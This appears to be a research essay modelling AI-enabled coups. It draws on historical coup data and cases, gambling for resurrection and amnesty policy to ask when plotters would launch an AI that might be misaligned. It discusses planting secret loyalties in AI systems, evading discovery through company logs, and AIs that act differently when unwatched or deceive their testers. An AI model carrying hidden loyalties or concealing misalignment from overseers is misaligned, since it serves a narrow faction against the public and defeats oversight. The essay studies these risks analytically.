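Leaders purged about one in six key plotters, counting soldiers and civilians together, and about one in twelve of everyone else. The gap was much wider among soldiers and security officials. After adjusting for length of service and for differences between leaders and between years, Goldring and Matthews estimated that an officer who had been a key plotter had about a 6.4% chance of being purged in a given year, compared with 0.5% for other officers. If that rate stayed constant, a key plotter would have a 28% chance of being purged within five years. The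 rate may well fall over time, though. Goldring and Matthews suspect that people who survive the early years become harder to remove or seem less threatening.

One explanation for why leaders remove their fellow plotters is that someone who has helped to overthrow one ruler has shown a willingness to overthrow another. A second is that key plotters have the strongest claim to share power, which is an obstacle for a leader who wants all of it. In Chile, the four chiefs who seized power in 1973 each had a vote, decided unanimously and planned to take turns as chairman. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief, made the others give up the rotation and accept majority rule. When Gustavo Leigh, the head of the air force, resisted him, Pinochet expelled Leigh from the junta and the air force.

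The evidence has weaknesses. Goldring and Matthews picked the ruling bodies for variety and for the quality of the surviving records rather than at random, and the comparison between the two groups of officers rests on only 18 purges. They describe their results as associations. Most key plotters were not purged.

But the figure of one in six probably understates the danger. Babrak Karmal, the second-in-command after the Afghan coup of 1978, lost his place in the politburo and went to Prague as ambassador, but he does not count as purged because he kept a seat on the party's central committee. Members who lost power because their leader fell do not count either. Leading a successful coup did not guarantee safety, as Hafizullah Amin, another of the Afghan plotters, had the new president, Nur Muhammad Taraki, assassinated. Of the 31 leaders whose dates Goldring and Matthews list, 12 headed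 the ruling body for less than a year, including Díaz, who led Guatemala's junta for two days in 1954. Pinochet headed Chile's for more than sixteen years. Some of the 12 handed over power by arrangement, and the sample deliberately mixes long and short regimes, so the proportion may not hold for coups in general.

Accomplices could be even less safe after an AI-enabled coup. Goldring and Matthews think dictators hesitate to purge officers because they need them against popular uprisings and foreign enemies. A leader whose AI ran the army would lose little by dismissing a general, or by dismissing an engineer who had helped build the system once the AI could maintain itself. Both would have less leverage than Leigh, who had an air force behind him. Accomplices who foresaw this might demand a system that obeyed only joint orders, but designing and checking one would take time, during which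 the plot could be discovered.

For the leader, however, past coups may understate the possible gain. Coups remove rulers because soldiers change sides, and an AI that stayed loyal would not do that. The leader could then rule securely for decades, a larger gain than almost any in the historical record.

### The stakes for different plotters

The same punishment or office can matter much more to one plotter than to another, depending on the life each would have had without a coup.

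For a head of state, that life may be about to change anyway. Bolsonaro had already lost the election, so prison was the only remaining threat. Yoon risked losing the last two years or so of his term. A leader who succeeds keeps a position he already enjoys, and leaders who illegally extend their own rule generally last longer than those who first come to power through a coup. In a democracy, W therefore looks large and P moderate, because failure usually leads to removal, although Bolsonaro's sentence shows that P can be much larger. A dictator who fails to extend his rule may be punished by rivals without a trial.

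A general or senior official already has a respectable career and a pension. Failure would probably end both and could well mean prison or death. Success offers a minister's post or a seat on the ruling council, with at least a one-in-six chance of a purge. For such an accomplice, P is often larger than W, which helps explain why a plotter must work so hard to persuade senior officers that the coup has already won. The officer who expects to become president risks the same penalty for a bigger prize.

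The head of an AI company is the hardest to place, because companies have rarely staged coups. Filan's point about comfortable lives applies most strongly here. A rich executive has a lot to lose, which raises P, and would gain little from more money, so W would have to come from power itself or from a belief that the coup would do good. An executive is also an outsider to the state, and in the African study rulers were more likely to punish outsiders without trial. In a democracy, an ordinary court would hear the case, and prosecutors would have to prove intent. That could be difficult if the only evidence was a hidden loyalty in an AI system, which the company might explain as an accident of training. An executive might therefore expect a low penalty as long as the plot involved only tampering with the system, and a much higher one once the company's machines had moved against the government.

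## Acting before the plot is discovered

An executive who has tampered with an AI system, or a general who has sounded out a few colleagues, may go unnoticed. In the model, the chance of staying unnoticed falls at the discovery rate, h, and a higher h always shortens testing. Real coups give a rough idea of how large h is, and they show that some plotters hurry to meet a date that has little to do with discovery.

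### Why a plot becomes harder to hide

The strategist Edward Luttwak (2016) describes the problem from the plotters' side in *Coup d'État*, a handbook he first published in 1968. Plotters must act quickly, he argues, because they are weak while a coup is under way and depend on most officers and officials waiting to see who wins. Many things must therefore happen at almost the same moment. That takes a lot of trained people, whom plotters can usually find only in the government's own armed forces.

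Plotters have to approach people whose job is to defend the government. An officer who is approached cannot tell whether the plot is competent, careless, or a loyalty test by the security service. Reporting the approach benefits him immediately, while any gain from joining would come later and is uncertain. Luttwak concludes that the natural response is to report it, and that plotters have to rely on friendship, family and ethnic ties to overcome this. Every approach adds to the risk of discovery, as does every additional person who knows that something is going on.

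Plotters who wait also lose their early supporters, who attract others for a while but drift back into neutrality or even opposition if nothing happens. Luttwak therefore thinks plotters can't fix a date long in advance and must act as soon as they have enough support. This is a stronger claim than the model makes, because the model holds h constant. In his account h rises as the plot grows, and plotters would face a deadline even if nobody informed on them.

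He also describes two things that help the plotters. Their moves generate rumours and misunderstandings as well as true reports, and security analysts can read only a limited number of these. A service that has identified a few plotters may also delay arresting them in the hope of catching the rest. A government can therefore know about a plot for some time while the plotters believe they are safe. But a sudden rise in reports on the eve of a coup may alarm the service into making arrests.

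Governments can raise h by spying on their own forces. Before Syria's civil war, Bashar al-Assad had five competing intelligence services, and Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had about twelve. Their agents sometimes start a plot to see who joins. The spies are also well placed to join a real plot, so rulers want several services watching each other.

Luttwak supports all this with examples and his own judgement rather than counts of plots. He also argues that commanders in a war can retrain soldiers and change their tactics after a mistake, but a coup is over too quickly for that, so the plotters have to get everything right beforehand. A plotter who found a fault in the AI on the day of the coup would probably have no time to correct it.

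### How often governments find plots first

In *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003), the political scientist Patrick McGowan counted plots, failed attempts and successes separately for 48 countries south of the Sahara. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, does the same worldwide.

| Events covered | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Plots that never reached an attempt | Plots as a share of all events |
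|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1956–2001 | 80 | 108 | 139 | 43% |
| World, 1945–2023 (earlier edition) | 443 | 352 | 205 | 21% |
| World, 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 24% |

Taken at face value, the African figures mean that governments stopped more than two in five known coup plots before an attempt began. About a third led to failed attempts, and a quarter succeeded.

To turn these shares into a monthly rate, we need to know how long plots last, and nobody has good figures for that. If the average plot takes six months to prepare, the African figures imply a discovery rate of about 0.09 a month and the latest world figures about 0.05. If plots take three months, both rates double. The model's middle value of 0.05 is therefore plausible, at least for conspiracies that recruit soldiers.

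However, the counts of plots are much less reliable than the counts of coups. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2016) are confident that their list includes every successful coup and consider their coverage of failed attempts good, but they call their coverage of plots "more questionable". They also separate discovered plots from alleged ones, which may be pretexts for repression. Similarly, the appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* marks a failed attempt as staged if the ruler is the only source for it and opponents accuse him of arranging it. If governments had invented half of the African plots, the share they discovered in time would fall from 43% to 27%.

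Coup datasets omit plots that were abandoned without being discovered. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event, and officers who discuss a plan, lose their nerve and keep quiet leave none. Occasionally such a plan comes to light because someone involved tries again. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* quotes a 1970 White House assessment that the Haitian colonel Octave Cayard had helped to plan a takeover the previous summer, when a heart attack incapacitated the dictator François Duvalier. Duvalier recovered, and in April 1970 Cayard led a failed attempt in which coastguard ships shelled the presidential palace. Lists of coups include this attempt but not the earlier plan.

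If there was one abandoned plot for every plot reported in Africa, governments discovered only 30% of all plots. There may have been many more abandoned plots, since it is easy to talk about a coup, and that would lower the share. But a government may quietly retire a disloyal colonel to avoid admitting that the army is divided, and counting those cases would raise the share.

The Cline Center's revisions show that the number is unsettled. Its February 2026 edition has 7% more successful coups and 37% more plots than the edition that ended in 2023. Most of the additions came from checking other researchers' lists, including events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The centre also reclassified an event in Brazil in December 2022, the month before Lula took office, from an attempt to a conspiracy.

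The shares also leave out plots that a leak damaged but did not stop. These are counted as failed attempts, although discovery was much of the reason they failed.

### Turkey, July 2016

The officers who tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan already faced a deadline at the beginning of August, when the council that decides on military promotions was due to meet. Many people expected it to dismiss officers with suspected links to Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. The government blames his followers for the coup attempt, but he denied involvement.

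According to Turkish prosecutors, the coup was to begin at three in the morning on Saturday 16 July. On Friday afternoon, an army major told the intelligence service that the plotters had assigned him to help seize its director. By early evening, the chief of the general staff had banned military flights and the movement of tanks. The plotters realised something had gone wrong and brought the start forward to about half past eight that evening.

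At around ten in the evening, soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul in front of crowds. About an hour later, the prime minister said on air that part of the army was attempting a coup. Soldiers took the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the army was in charge, but private channels stayed on the air. Shortly before half past midnight, Erdoğan, who was on holiday on the coast, appeared on one of them by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. The commandos sent to seize him reached his hotel after he had left. By morning the coup had collapsed, and about 250 people, not counting the plotters, had died.

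Starting early clearly hurt the plotters. At three in the morning, the planned hour, the streets would have been nearly empty, and Erdoğan would probably have been asleep in his hotel. But the plotters had other weaknesses that starting on time would not have fixed. The chief of the general staff refused to join them even after they took him prisoner, and the general commanding the army in Istanbul publicly opposed them. In the 2016 edition of his handbook, Luttwak had warned that seizing a radio station gains plotters little now that people get their news from many channels and from social media.

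The plotters could also no longer realistically wait until three, because the government would probably have arrested them first. They took a worse gamble because the better one was gone, as the model predicts for a plotter who suddenly faces a high h. The informant did what Luttwak expects of an officer in his position.

### Moscow, August 1991

The men who deposed the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev for three days wanted to act before 20 August 1991, when he was due to sign a treaty that would give much of the central government's power to the Soviet republics. In late July he and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, had also discussed dismissing several senior ministers, in a conversation that the KGB is widely believed to have bugged.

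Discovery was hardly a danger to this group, because the people who would normally have investigated a coup were organising it. The group included the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the defence minister, the interior minister, the prime minister and the vice-president. Even so, in June the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, had warned Gorbachev that several of these men were plotting against him, but Gorbachev did not take the warning seriously.

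On 18 August 1991 a delegation flew to Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and asked him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and the plotters cut off his telephones and kept him there. The next morning they announced that an emergency committee had taken over, and tanks drove into Moscow. A KGB special unit was near Yeltsin's country house but had no order to arrest him. Yeltsin drove to the Russian parliament, where the telephones still worked, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike.

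The committee prepared to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Commanders of the units assigned to the attack hesitated or refused, and it never took place. The next day the defence ministry withdrew the troops.

The plotters had no workable plan if Gorbachev refused, and had not settled what to do about Yeltsin. The treaty date explains some of this, since they began meeting in earnest only after Gorbachev went on holiday in early August. But KGB staff had been drafting emergency measures since December 1990, and arresting Yeltsin on the first morning would have required only an order. The plotters' reluctance to shed blood and their assumption that people would obey them probably mattered more than haste.

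The plotters did not learn whether their special forces would attack until they needed them to. A plotter who relies on AI could have the same problem, because an AI that performed well in every rehearsal may still behave differently when it has real power.

### Aum Shinrikyo, 1995

Neither coup involved a technology that could escape the plotters' control. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, comes closer. It secretly made a chemical weapon and used it in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. It was not attempting a coup in the usual sense, since its members came from outside the state.

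On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near one of Aum Shinrikyo's sites. The group stopped production and destroyed much of its supply. In March it learned, partly through members in the armed forces, that the police were about to raid its premises. It hurriedly made more sarin, and on 20 March five members released it on the Tokyo subway, apparently to disrupt the investigation. More than a dozen people died and thousands needed treatment. The police raided the group's sites two days later and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, in May.

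The rushed product was of poor quality, which probably saved many lives. It also endangered the attackers, at least one of whom fell ill. So a covert group hurried a dangerous technology because it expected the police to come, and it accepted more risk to its own people than it needed to.

Aum had reacted to exposure in January by hiding and destroying evidence, but by March a raid was days away. This suggests that a known, imminent deadline pushes plotters into action more reliably than a general fear of discovery does, though one group's behaviour can't establish that. Aum also differs from plotters who hope to govern a country, because it wanted to cause mass death and had little to lose if the weapon harmed bystanders.

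Aum also kept its secret for a long time, even though many members knew something about the weapons programme. Nearly nine months passed between the Matsumoto attack and the police raids. A large conspiracy can have a low h if its members are devoted and the police are cautious.

### Whether AI would change the discovery rate

In Luttwak's account, the main danger to a plotter is an officer who is approached and reports it. A plotter who could use AI instead of officers would avoid that danger, which could greatly weaken the pressure that is supposed to make plotters careless. Suppose each accomplice has a 1% chance a month of giving the plot away. The discovery rate is then about 0.2 a month with twenty accomplices and about 0.03 with three. In the model's worked case, this reduction lowers the risk of misalignment that the plotter accepts from 29% to 6% and lengthens testing from 1.1 months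 to 4.4.

A plotter who relied on AI would also have fewer accomplices who could change their minds. The plotter could then wait until the AI was ready, rather than having to strike before colonels lost interest.

Computer records raise the rate again. Companies log what their systems do and who has changed them, and they often keep old versions. Unlike a nervous colonel, a log can't be won over, and it remains available for years. But it exposes nothing until someone reads it. Luttwak's point about overloaded analysts applies here, although AI could also help investigators read far more than they can now. If records added 0.05 a month to the risk of a plotter with three accomplices, h would be 0.08, and the plotter would stop testing after 2.6 months at a 14% risk. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because no AI-enabled coup has happened and nobody has measured either rate.

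Whether a plot is discovered depends largely on who controls the records. In 1977 South Korea merged three military security services into one at the urging of the United States, which wanted better coordination against North Korean attacks. Two years later, after the president's assassination, the merged service's commander, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power. Luttwak thinks Chun could not have done this while three services were competing. A company where one team reads all the logs has a similar weakness, since an executive who controlled that team would have about as little to fear from discovery as Kryuchkov did in Moscow.

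### A secret loyalty that could wait

A plotter who has already planted a secret loyalty in an AI system may have no pressing deadline. The system could do ordinary work for years while the plotter tested it further or waited for a better moment. At a discovery rate of 0.005 a month, the plot would have a 74% chance of still being secret after five years. In the worked case, such a plotter would test for nearly eight months and stop at a 1% risk, which is close to the opposite of what the argument predicts.

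Waiting has its own dangers. At any point someone could run a new test on a stored copy of the AI, as in Davidson's example of a test run five years later, and better tests may appear in the meantime. Companies also replace their systems often. The AI's loyalty would have to survive each replacement, and each one could lead a colleague to notice something odd or leave the AI with a goal that nobody intended.

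A plotter could also rush earlier, when building the loyalty into the AI systems. In a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the head of an AI company expects the government to take control of his work and fears he will lose his chance. He decides to make the systems loyal right away and work out later whether and how to use them.

A deadline of that kind applies to the stage when mistakes enter the system. The plotter could look for them in the years that follow only if the government or the company's other managers left him enough access to run his own tests.

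## Taking worse gambles to escape punishment

Fear of discovery can make a plotter stop testing early, but it does not explain why anyone would launch an AI system after the tests had found a problem. Most people would give up at that point, but someone who has already committed a serious crime may have no safe way to do so, and may prefer a bad gamble to certain punishment. Political scientists have studied rulers in this position, usually while losing a war, and economists have studied companies close to bankruptcy. Neither group studied plotters, so their findings are indirect evidence.

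### Why a leader might keep fighting a losing war

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet that is bad on average because the current course leads to personal ruin. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) traces it to the difficulty of supervising leaders. Citizens usually know much less than their head of state about whether a war is wise, so they judge the result and remove leaders whose wars go badly. This discourages reckless wars, but citizens will sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible choice and was unlucky. Judging by results can also lead a leader to continue a failing war that well-informed citizens would end, because ending it would mean losing office.

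Suppose a president can end a losing war today by giving up a province of one million people. If she fights on, she has a 20% chance of keeping the province and an 80% chance of losing it along with another of the same size. The country loses an average of 1.6 million people if she fights on, not counting deaths in the fighting, so it should settle. But the president will certainly lose office if she settles and has a 20% chance of keeping it if she fights on, so she will fight on as long as losing office is equally unpleasant either way.

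Leaders who lose office irregularly, usually through a coup, tend to fare much worse afterwards than those who leave in the regular way, for example after an election. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that about 8% of leaders who left in the regular way went into exile or prison or died a violent or judicial death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly.

Suppose the president in the example values staying in office at 10, quiet retirement at 0 and the punishments at −10. Given the chances of punishment above, a regular exit is worth −0.8 to her on average, and an irregular one −8. If a failed war ends in a coup, fighting on is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−8), or −4.4. She will settle if that means losing the next election, since −0.8 is better than −4.4. If settling would itself provoke a coup, she will fight on, since −4.4 is better than −8. Her choice changes because her prospects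 after a settlement differ, though the military situation is the same.

### Goemans and Fey's model

In Downs and Rocke's account, leaders gamble because citizens lack information that leaders have. Goemans and Fey's *Risky but Rational* (2008) presents a model in which leaders gamble even though everyone has the same information.

The outcome of a war lies on a scale from 0 (the worst for the leader's country) to 1 (the best). The leader cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of a fixed group of people. Each member is more likely to give that support when the outcome is better. When the outcome is very bad, a small improvement hardly helps, because the leader still falls well short of a majority. A small improvement helps much more near the point where half the group would be satisfied, and adds little once the leader is safe. A graph of the leader's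 chance of staying in office against the outcome is therefore S-shaped. On the lower part of the curve, an improvement raises that chance more than an equally large setback lowers it, so the leader prefers risk.

For example, suppose the group has 200 members, each of whom supports the leader with a probability equal to the outcome. If the war is heading for an outcome of 0.4, the leader has well under a 1% chance of getting a majority. A new offensive might produce 0.6 two times out of three and 0 otherwise. The average outcome is still 0.4, but the leader's chance of survival rises to about two-thirds.

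In Goemans and Fey's model, leaders can choose any gamble that leaves the average outcome unchanged. A leader might strip soldiers from one part of the front to attack elsewhere, or try an untested weapon. The model then adds bargaining, in which one leader either proposes a settlement or gambles, and the other can accept the proposal or gamble instead. A leader who is winning dislikes risk. If the winner's supporters care more about the war than the loser's do, the winner offers the loser enough to settle and the war ends. If the loser's supporters care more, settling would take too large a concession, and the winner prefers to face the gamble.

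Their test case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones. Germany's leaders did not expect to win by ordinary means. They had refused political reform and hoped to reward workers for their sacrifices with conquered land and payments from the enemy. They feared that a peace without such gains would bring revolution. Britain's leaders were extending the vote and could survive a less profitable peace, but they expected to win and demanded terms that Germany was certain to reject.

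The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing bet that would probably bring the United States into the war. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines. He gave way, and the campaign began on 1 February. On 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

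There is good evidence that Germany's leaders feared for their positions, but it is less clear that the gamble was bad for Germany. If Germany was going to lose anyway, a chancellor with no fear for himself might have taken the same risk. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that a single case, chosen for its importance, can't replace a test on many wars. They also leave out what happens to leaders after they lose office, and suggest adding it, since total defeat may bring a much worse fate than moderate defeat. This omission is serious for plotters, because a misaligned AI might treat them far worse than a court would.

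### Whether frightened leaders really take more risks

Idi Amin's 1978 attack on Tanzania, which provoked the invasion that overthrew him, looks like such a gamble. Uganda's economy was collapsing and the army that kept Amin in power was restless. He began purging his inner circle, and his second-in-command, General Adrisi, was in a highly suspicious car accident. Adrisi's supporters in the army revolted, and when the survivors fled over the border, Amin sent troops after them. Goemans reports that contemporaries saw the attack mainly as a way to deal with the threat from Amin's own soldiers. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers and concluded that Amin's men had executed them as mutineers and left the bodies to look like battle casualties.

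In Goemans's data as a whole, international conflict barely affected a leader's chance of leaving office in the regular way but significantly affected the chance of an irregular exit. Earlier studies treated all exits alike, and he thinks this is why they found little sign that insecure leaders start wars. Chiozza and Goemans developed this argument in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), which covers more than eighty years of conflict around the world and, in more detail, Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918. They found that leaders who feared forcible removal were more likely to start conflicts, while those who expected to leave in the regular way had little to gain from fighting.

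Debs and Goemans reached a similar conclusion about concessions in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). In their model, leaders will concede more to keep the peace if the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and if losing office has milder consequences. They found that this helped predict which kinds of non-democratic government became involved in wars.

*The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco, 2011) argued that citizens punish a leader for defeat if that leader started the war or has political ties to the one who did. A successor without such ties can admit that the war was a mistake. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok, 2016) studied government and rebel leaders and found that those responsible for a civil war were more likely to fight on to a clear victory or a clear defeat. Rebel leaders resemble coup plotters more than elected presidents do, because they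 have already broken the law and their enemies may kill them. A small conspiracy also has nobody uninvolved who could take over and call it off.

However, in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. This is compatible with their later book if most insecure leaders expect to leave office in the ordinary way, but it means that insecurity alone does not make leaders reckless. They also found in 2004 that victory did not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office, so leaders who gamble on a war may overestimate how much winning would help them. All these studies also compare leaders who differ in many ways. Reckless people may be more likely both to make violent enemies and to start wars, in which case fear of punishment would explain less than it seems to.

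Coups can themselves be gambles of this kind. Goemans suggests that a lost war encourages coups partly because it often leads to a reorganisation of the armed forces, which would end the careers of officers who had performed badly. If he is right, some plotters were already likely to lose their careers before they began plotting, and would still face that if they gave up the plot.

### Companies close to bankruptcy

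Economists have a similar theory about companies in debt. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company with large debts makes a risky investment that succeeds, the shareholders keep most of the gain. If it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss. Jensen and Meckling argued in 1976 that this gives shareholders a reason to take more risk at the lenders' expense, which economists call risk-shifting.

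Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found the opposite among 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. The industry suits the question because exploring for a new field is much riskier than drilling in a proven one. In his sample, 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of wells in proven areas. Companies spent an average of 32% of their investment on exploration. That share was about a fifth lower than average in the quarter of observations with the most debt, and about a quarter lower in the year before a bankruptcy, although his data contained only 16 bankruptcies.

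Companies that plan to be cautious may feel able to borrow more, so Gilje also looked at the sudden falls in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008. He compared companies with similar debts but different mixes of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the harder-hit companies and from 4% to 18% for the others. The harder-hit companies then cut the risky share of their investment by about 24 percentage points relative to the others. This is a very large effect, based on two price collapses in one industry.

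The reduction was concentrated among companies with short-term debt, bank loans and strict loan conditions. None of the conditions limited exploration directly, but a company that breaches one gives its bank more influence. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied companies hit by hurricanes. Those in moderate difficulty did move into riskier and less valuable lines of business, but those in severe difficulty did not, because they had breached their loan conditions and their creditors had gained control.

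So desperate companies often hold back because someone else, such as a bank, has power over them, and a plotter has no bank. Gilje also notes that companies may behave well because they expect to borrow again, but a plotter who expects to be in prison next year has little use for a good reputation. His results are therefore strong evidence against assuming that people near ruin always gamble, but weaker evidence against expecting it when nobody supervises them. The closest equivalent to a bank in a conspiracy is an accomplice who has less to fear from stopping and controls something the others need, such as the passwords to the AI system.

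### A plotter who finds signs of misalignment

In the model of testing, the plotter could give up without penalty. Now let x be the expected penalty for abandoning the plot, which is the chance that the authorities find out afterwards multiplied by the punishment. As before, W is the gain from success, M is the loss if the AI is misaligned, and m is the plotter's current estimate of the chance of misalignment.

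Acting is worth (1 − m)W − mM on average, and giving up is worth −x. The plotter goes ahead if

W − m(W + M) > −x

which means as long as

m < (W + x)/(W + M)

The table gives this limit for W = 1.

| Expected penalty for giving up (x) | Limit if M = 1 | Limit if M = 3 | Limit if M = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a safe exit) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 38% | 15% |
| 1 | any risk short of certainty | 50% | 20% |
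| 3 | any risk | any risk short of certainty | 40% |

If an AI takeover would be as bad as success would be good (M = 1), a plotter with a safe exit stops when misalignment is more likely than not. One who expects to lose as much by giving up as by being betrayed goes ahead unless misalignment is certain. A plotter who thinks a takeover would be nine times as bad as success would be good stops once the chance of misalignment reaches 40%, even when giving up is worth −3.

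This limit differs from m*, the risk at which further testing stops being worthwhile. A plotter who faces a 50% risk but has time to correct the system would normally do so, and the model's worked example starts from that situation. The limit determines the plotter's choice once time has run out or corrections have stopped working.

Suppose a plotter in the worked case has tested until the risk is 9% and then sees a warning sign, such as the AI behaving differently when it seems to believe nobody is watching. If half of misaligned systems and one in twenty sound ones show this sign, the plotter should now put the risk at 50%. A second, independent sign of the same kind would raise it to 91%. With M = 1 and a safe exit, the plotter is undecided after the first sign and stops after the second. With x = 0.5, the plotter continues after the first sign and stops after the second. With x = 1, the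 plotter continues after both, provided there is no time for further correction.

This calculation assumes that plotters see the evidence and read it correctly, whatever their optimism or their feelings about losses. But they may never see some of it. In 1917, German generals privately expected war with the United States but seem to have played down that danger to ministers. An engineer who feared the consequences of cancelling a coup could similarly tell the leader that a warning sign was a harmless error.

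The value of x is likely to rise as a plot progresses and leaves more witnesses and records. If a general who has recruited ten officers puts the chance of later exposure at one in three and the penalty at 3, x is 1. A harsh punishment can therefore rule out retreat even when the plotter would probably escape it.

A president in these studies who gambles on a losing war and fails often ends up roughly where she would have been anyway, but a plotter who gambles on a misaligned AI may end up much worse off than in prison. The studies support the idea that people take more risk when they have no safe way out, but they don't show how much a plotter would fear the AI.

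### Whether a way out makes people less reckless

If the formula is right, an easier exit should make people stop sooner. Krcmaric tested something close to this in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), using statistics on exile, civil wars and mass atrocities. For decades, a ruler responsible for atrocities could retire abroad fairly safely. That changed around 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet in London. Krcmaric found that rulers responsible for atrocities then became less likely than other rulers to go into exile. They also fought longer civil wars, as the formula predicts.

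Exile also works only if the ruler believes the offer. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted refuge in Nigeria in 2003. Three years later an international court had him in custody, and it eventually sentenced him to fifty years in prison. Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, fought on in 2011 until rebels killed him. Gaddafi may have had several reasons for staying, but Taylor's experience could hardly have encouraged him to leave. In the model, if a plotter faces a penalty of 2 and thinks an amnesty has only a 50% chance of holding, x is still 1. With M = 1, that plotter will accept any risk short of certainty. If the plotter is 90% sure the amnesty will hold, x falls to 0.2 and the highest risk the plotter will accept falls to 60%.

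Price-fixing cartels provide evidence about secret conspiracies. In 1993 the United States Department of Justice began guaranteeing immunity to the first company that confessed before an investigation started. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Miller examined twenty years of American prosecutions and found that the number of cartels discovered rose after the change, then fell below its old level. He inferred that the authorities were catching more cartels and that fewer were forming, and estimated that the policy cut cartel formation by more than half. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so this estimate depends on his model.

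Leniency works on cartels largely because it makes members distrust one another, since each knows that a partner could confess first and leave the others to be punished. In a coup plot, the same distrust would raise the discovery rate. In the worked case, raising that rate from 0.05 to 0.1 a month increases the risk that the plotter accepts from 9% to 17% and shortens testing from 3.4 months to 2.2. A cartel that learns a member has confessed can do little except stop or confess too, but plotters can launch early, as the Turkish officers did in 2016.

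The American policy also excluded any company that was clearly the leader or originator of the cartel. This is reasonable for price-fixing, but in an AI-enabled coup it would deny amnesty to the person who decides whether to launch the coup. An amnesty meant to prevent a reckless launch would have to include the leader, and that is the hardest kind of amnesty to justify to the public.

### What a way out costs in deterrence

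An exit makes plotting less frightening, so it may lead more people to try. Krcmaric found a similar trade-off in the threat of prosecution, which kept some rulers fighting but also seems to have deterred others from committing atrocities. Motta and Polo showed in 2003 that leniency for cartel members can encourage price-fixing by lowering the fines that companies expect to pay. Miller's results suggest that in the United States, the fear of betrayal outweighed this effect.

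A government can keep the punishment severe for plotters it catches and lower it only for those who come forward before acting. The lower penalty then encourages plotting only by giving people a chance to withdraw, which matters most to those who expect they might need it.

Suppose 100 plots begin, half with a misaligned AI, and none is discovered. If giving up is worse for the plotters than being betrayed by their AI, they all launch, even those whose tests find a fault, leaving 50 misaligned launches and 50 plotters in power with a loyal AI. Now suppose the government offers an amnesty that plotters trust, tests find every fault, and the number of plots doubles to 200. The 100 plotters with faulty systems withdraw, so there are no misaligned launches, but 100 plotters take power instead of 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an AI takeover would be than a human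 dictatorship.

If the tests find only half of the faults, the amnesty removes only 50 of the 100 faulty systems. The other 50 are launched, so there are as many misaligned launches as before and twice as many dictators. An amnesty can help only if the plotter knows that something is wrong, and a deceptively misaligned AI may give no sign of it.

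## Who plots coups and how they judge their chances

An amnesty or a failed AI test can change a plotter's plans only if the plotter weighs the odds. People often picture coup plotters as reckless gamblers who ignore the odds, and such plotters would probably rush an AI system into use whatever the punishment or test results. Political scientists who have studied soldiers during coups describe more cautious people, who hold back until they expect to win. Both pictures may be accurate, because most officers never plot, and those who do may be unusually optimistic.

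### Who leads coups

In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them, and civilians led only a few. Senior officers were the largest group, but soldiers of middle and low rank led a substantial share.

In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) sorted 477 military coups and coup attempts by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. Outsiders led 286 of them (60%). Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count him as an outsider the first time and an insider the second, because by then he sat on the ruling junta.

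Insiders know the ministers and commanders whose reactions will decide whether a coup succeeds, so they can judge its chances better than outsiders, who have to guess. The head of an AI company would understand the technology well but know little about the army.

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) distinguishes three motives for coups: personal ambition, a claim to be saving the country, and self-preservation. Idi Amin's overthrow of the Ugandan president Milton Obote in 1971 is an example of self-preservation, since Obote was trying to remove him from his command. An officer about to lose his command may accept odds that an ambitious general with a secure career would refuse.

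### Soldiers who want to be on the winning side

The best evidence of caution comes from people who took part in coups. Singh's *Seizing Power*, the book behind Davidson's description of coups, draws on 300 hours of interviews with them, and most of its case studies come from Ghana. Orbach's (2017) review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they chose the side that seemed more likely to win.

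They were also reluctant to fight, because both sides in a coup want to govern the country and a civil war would ruin it. Once one side starts losing, it usually surrenders or flees. During a coup it is hard to tell who is winning and very dangerous to pick the wrong side, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out, so officers pay close attention to what other officers seem to be doing.

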